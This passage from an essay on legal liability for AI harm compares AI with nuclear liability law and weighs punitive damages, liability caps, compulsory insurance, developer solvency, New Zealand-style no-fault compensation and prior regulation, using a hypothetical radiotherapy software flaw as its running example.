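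Some AI disasters would be so large that nobody could insure them and no court could collect the damages. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes that courts add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a company's AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, an average loss of 100 million dollars, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident of the same kind. If the court adds a billion dollars in punitive damages after the minor accident, the company expects to pay 100 million dollars on average for a risk that would otherwise cost it little. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. He would also require companies to carry more insurance for models with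 more dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk by him.

The weak point of Weil's proposal is that a jury would have to estimate the chance of disaster, and the award would change a hundredfold depending on whether it settled on 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the minor accident did 10 million dollars of damage, a billion-dollar award would be 100 times the compensation. Price-Anderson bars punitive damages against anyone whose liability the government has agreed to cover, so a legislature that copied it could not simply add Weil's proposal.

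Weil acknowledges that his method depends on a smaller accident happening first, which gives courts the chance to award the extra damages. Dangers that cause harm late are often unlikely to produce such an accident. The radiotherapy software, for example, would seem to work well for years. The patients also cannot prove who should receive compensation, even though courts could collect a sum of fifty million dollars.

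### Where the comparison with nuclear power breaks down

A reactor has one licensed operator, while the radiotherapy software involves a model developer, a medical software company and dozens of hospitals. Tran thinks choosing one of them to bear all the liability may be nearly impossible in practice, because their contributions are hard to trace and firms at the end of the chain may be too small to pay. Trout would choose the developer, citing research finding that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply and that users can do less to prevent it as systems become more autonomous. Trout's argument is convincing for an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, but less so for the radiotherapy software, because the firm that made the image model may not have known it would be used to plan treatments. The company that sold the finished product is a better choice there, provided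 the law requires it to carry insurance.

Channelling all liability to one party also protects others who were careless. Germany and Austria objected to this during negotiations on the Paris Convention. If only the software company were liable, a hospital that ignored its warnings would owe its patients no compensation.

A nuclear accident has a place and usually a date, and the time limit runs from that date. Tran expects disputes over what would count as an "AI incident". Trout's criteria could settle many of these disputes in a case like a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. But the radiotherapy flaw, with 50 million dollars of harm spread over decades and no single event, would probably meet none of his criteria. Trout acknowledges that regulation through insurance also has difficulty with diffuse harm, because it depends on what the courts will award.

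Liability caps are the most controversial part of the model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that Price-Anderson limits what the industry pays without limiting the danger. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where damage to the public has exceeded 90 billion dollars. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors on one site would be capped at 47.8 billion. Critics call the difference a subsidy. The industry's supporters reply that the money is certain to be available and reaches victims faster than it would through ordinary lawsuits.

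Trout answers that every company's liability is already capped at what it can pay before going bankrupt, and that victims would be better off with compulsory insurance and a legal cap well above that amount. He also doubts that a cap far above 200 billion dollars would make developers any more careful. His argument holds only if the cap exceeds the company's assets. A cap of 2 billion dollars, the minimum cover he proposes, would spare Alphabet or Microsoft a large amount of liability that they could pay, though his proposal does not require a cap that low. A legislature can also require insurance without capping liability, and the case for doing so seems stronger where companies are rich.

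A similar scheme for AI would also have fewer contributors. The second layer of nuclear coverage draws on 95 reactors, and operators owe at most 158 million dollars for each. Five AI developers would each owe 3 billion dollars to reach the same total, and one bankruptcy would remove a fifth of it.

Ball's plan goes further than a cap. Developers could volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government licenses, and in return they would not face ordinary damages claims when customers misused their models. This gives developers a good reason to accept oversight early. But a person injured in 2050 could lose her claim because the developer was certified in 2027, when the certifiers knew much less. Nuclear law is stricter, since operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders they failed to keep out. Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to be liable for misuse on the same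 principle.

Recent American laws on advanced AI do little about time limits on lawsuits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, are aimed at catastrophic harm, but state officials enforce them and neither gives people harmed by a model a new right to sue. Victims therefore have to rely on their state's ordinary rules, such as Florida's 12-year cut-off for products. California's law requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the full versions for only five years, so those records may no longer exist when a harm appears decades later.

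### Whether developers could pay in 2056

Trout tested whether AI companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most he thinks insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors put in more money. To his surprise, he concluded that limited assets were less of a problem for the industry than the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders. He doubted that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

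Such figures go out of date quickly because the companies are growing. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about 2 billion dollars. OpenAI's annual revenue grew from 200 million dollars in 2022 to 3.7 billion in 2024, and the company projected 13 billion for 2025. Its losses were growing too, and its own projections implied they could reach 14 billion in 2026.

Even at 2 billion dollars a year, about nine days of Anthropic's revenue would have covered the radiotherapy patients' 50 million. Its ability to pay in 2056 depends on whether it still exists and what else it owes. A developer with a 99% chance of surviving each year has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years; at 95% a year, the chance is 21%. If a developer fails, its suppliers will claim alongside its victims. A bankrupt developer with 30 billion dollars in assets might owe 100 billion on broken computing contracts and 20 billion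 to injured people. If all these claims rank equally, the victims receive 25 cents in the dollar. A developer's spending commitments therefore matter to future victims at least as much as its revenue.

Many of the companies behind late harm will not be large. The radiotherapy company could well have 60 employees and one product. For firms like this, the most useful part of the nuclear model is compulsory insurance, provided that insurers write it on an occurrence basis and date the injury to the day of treatment.

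### No-fault compensation and prior regulation

Since 1974, a public body in New Zealand, now called the Accident Compensation Corporation, has covered personal injury by accident regardless of fault. It pays for treatment and rehabilitation and normally replaces 80% of lost earnings. In exchange, injured people cannot sue for compensation, though they can still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Levies on employers, workers and vehicle owners fund the scheme, and taxes fund cover for people without earnings.

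Much of the scheme suits harm that appears late. The corporation pays even if the company responsible went out of business 20 years ago. People should claim within 12 months, but the corporation can reject a late claim only if the delay makes the claim harder to decide. The scheme covers injuries from medical treatment, including those due to faulty equipment, so a patient with an obvious burn caused by the radiotherapy software could claim without finding out which firm's model had miscalculated.

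The patients with second cancers would probably get nothing under New Zealand's scheme, which generally excludes illness unless work or medical treatment caused it. In 2007 the country's Court of Appeal held that claimants must still show that the treatment probably caused the injury, so a 20% chance that it did would not be enough, just as in an ordinary court. A scheme that paid for every cancer regardless of its cause would avoid the problem, but it would be general sickness insurance, and the software company would make no specific contribution.

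No-fault schemes also weaken the incentive to take care. A foreign AI company with no staff in New Zealand pays no levy there, however many people its product injures. Trout regards national compensation funds as the worst kind of insurance in this respect and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation. His example is the American oil spill fund, financed mainly by a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Tran finds that many scholars support no-fault compensation where AI makes causes hard to prove, but far fewer support having governments pay for it. International bodies set up no-fault schemes for Covid vaccines, which served an urgent public need, whereas AI companies mostly develop their products for profit. Public backing would let those companies keep the gains while taxpayers covered the losses.

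A levy on the companies would meet that objection, but the patients would still have cancer. The argument for regulating beforehand is strongest here, because the flaw is far easier to find in the radiation doses than in the illnesses. Suppose the software gives healthy tissue 1.5% too much radiation on average, and plans normally vary by about 3% either way. An independent physicist who recalculated 100 plans with different software could measure the average to within about 0.3%, so a 1.5% error would be clear. A registry would need thousands of patients and many years to find the same flaw.

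Such a test works only if someone must repeat it after each significant update and keep the results. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japan's nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. They want AI developers to document which risks they accepted and why. Regulators can also require tests only for dangers that someone has thought of. A physicist would think to check the dose, but few developers of general-purpose systems have such an obvious quantity to measure.
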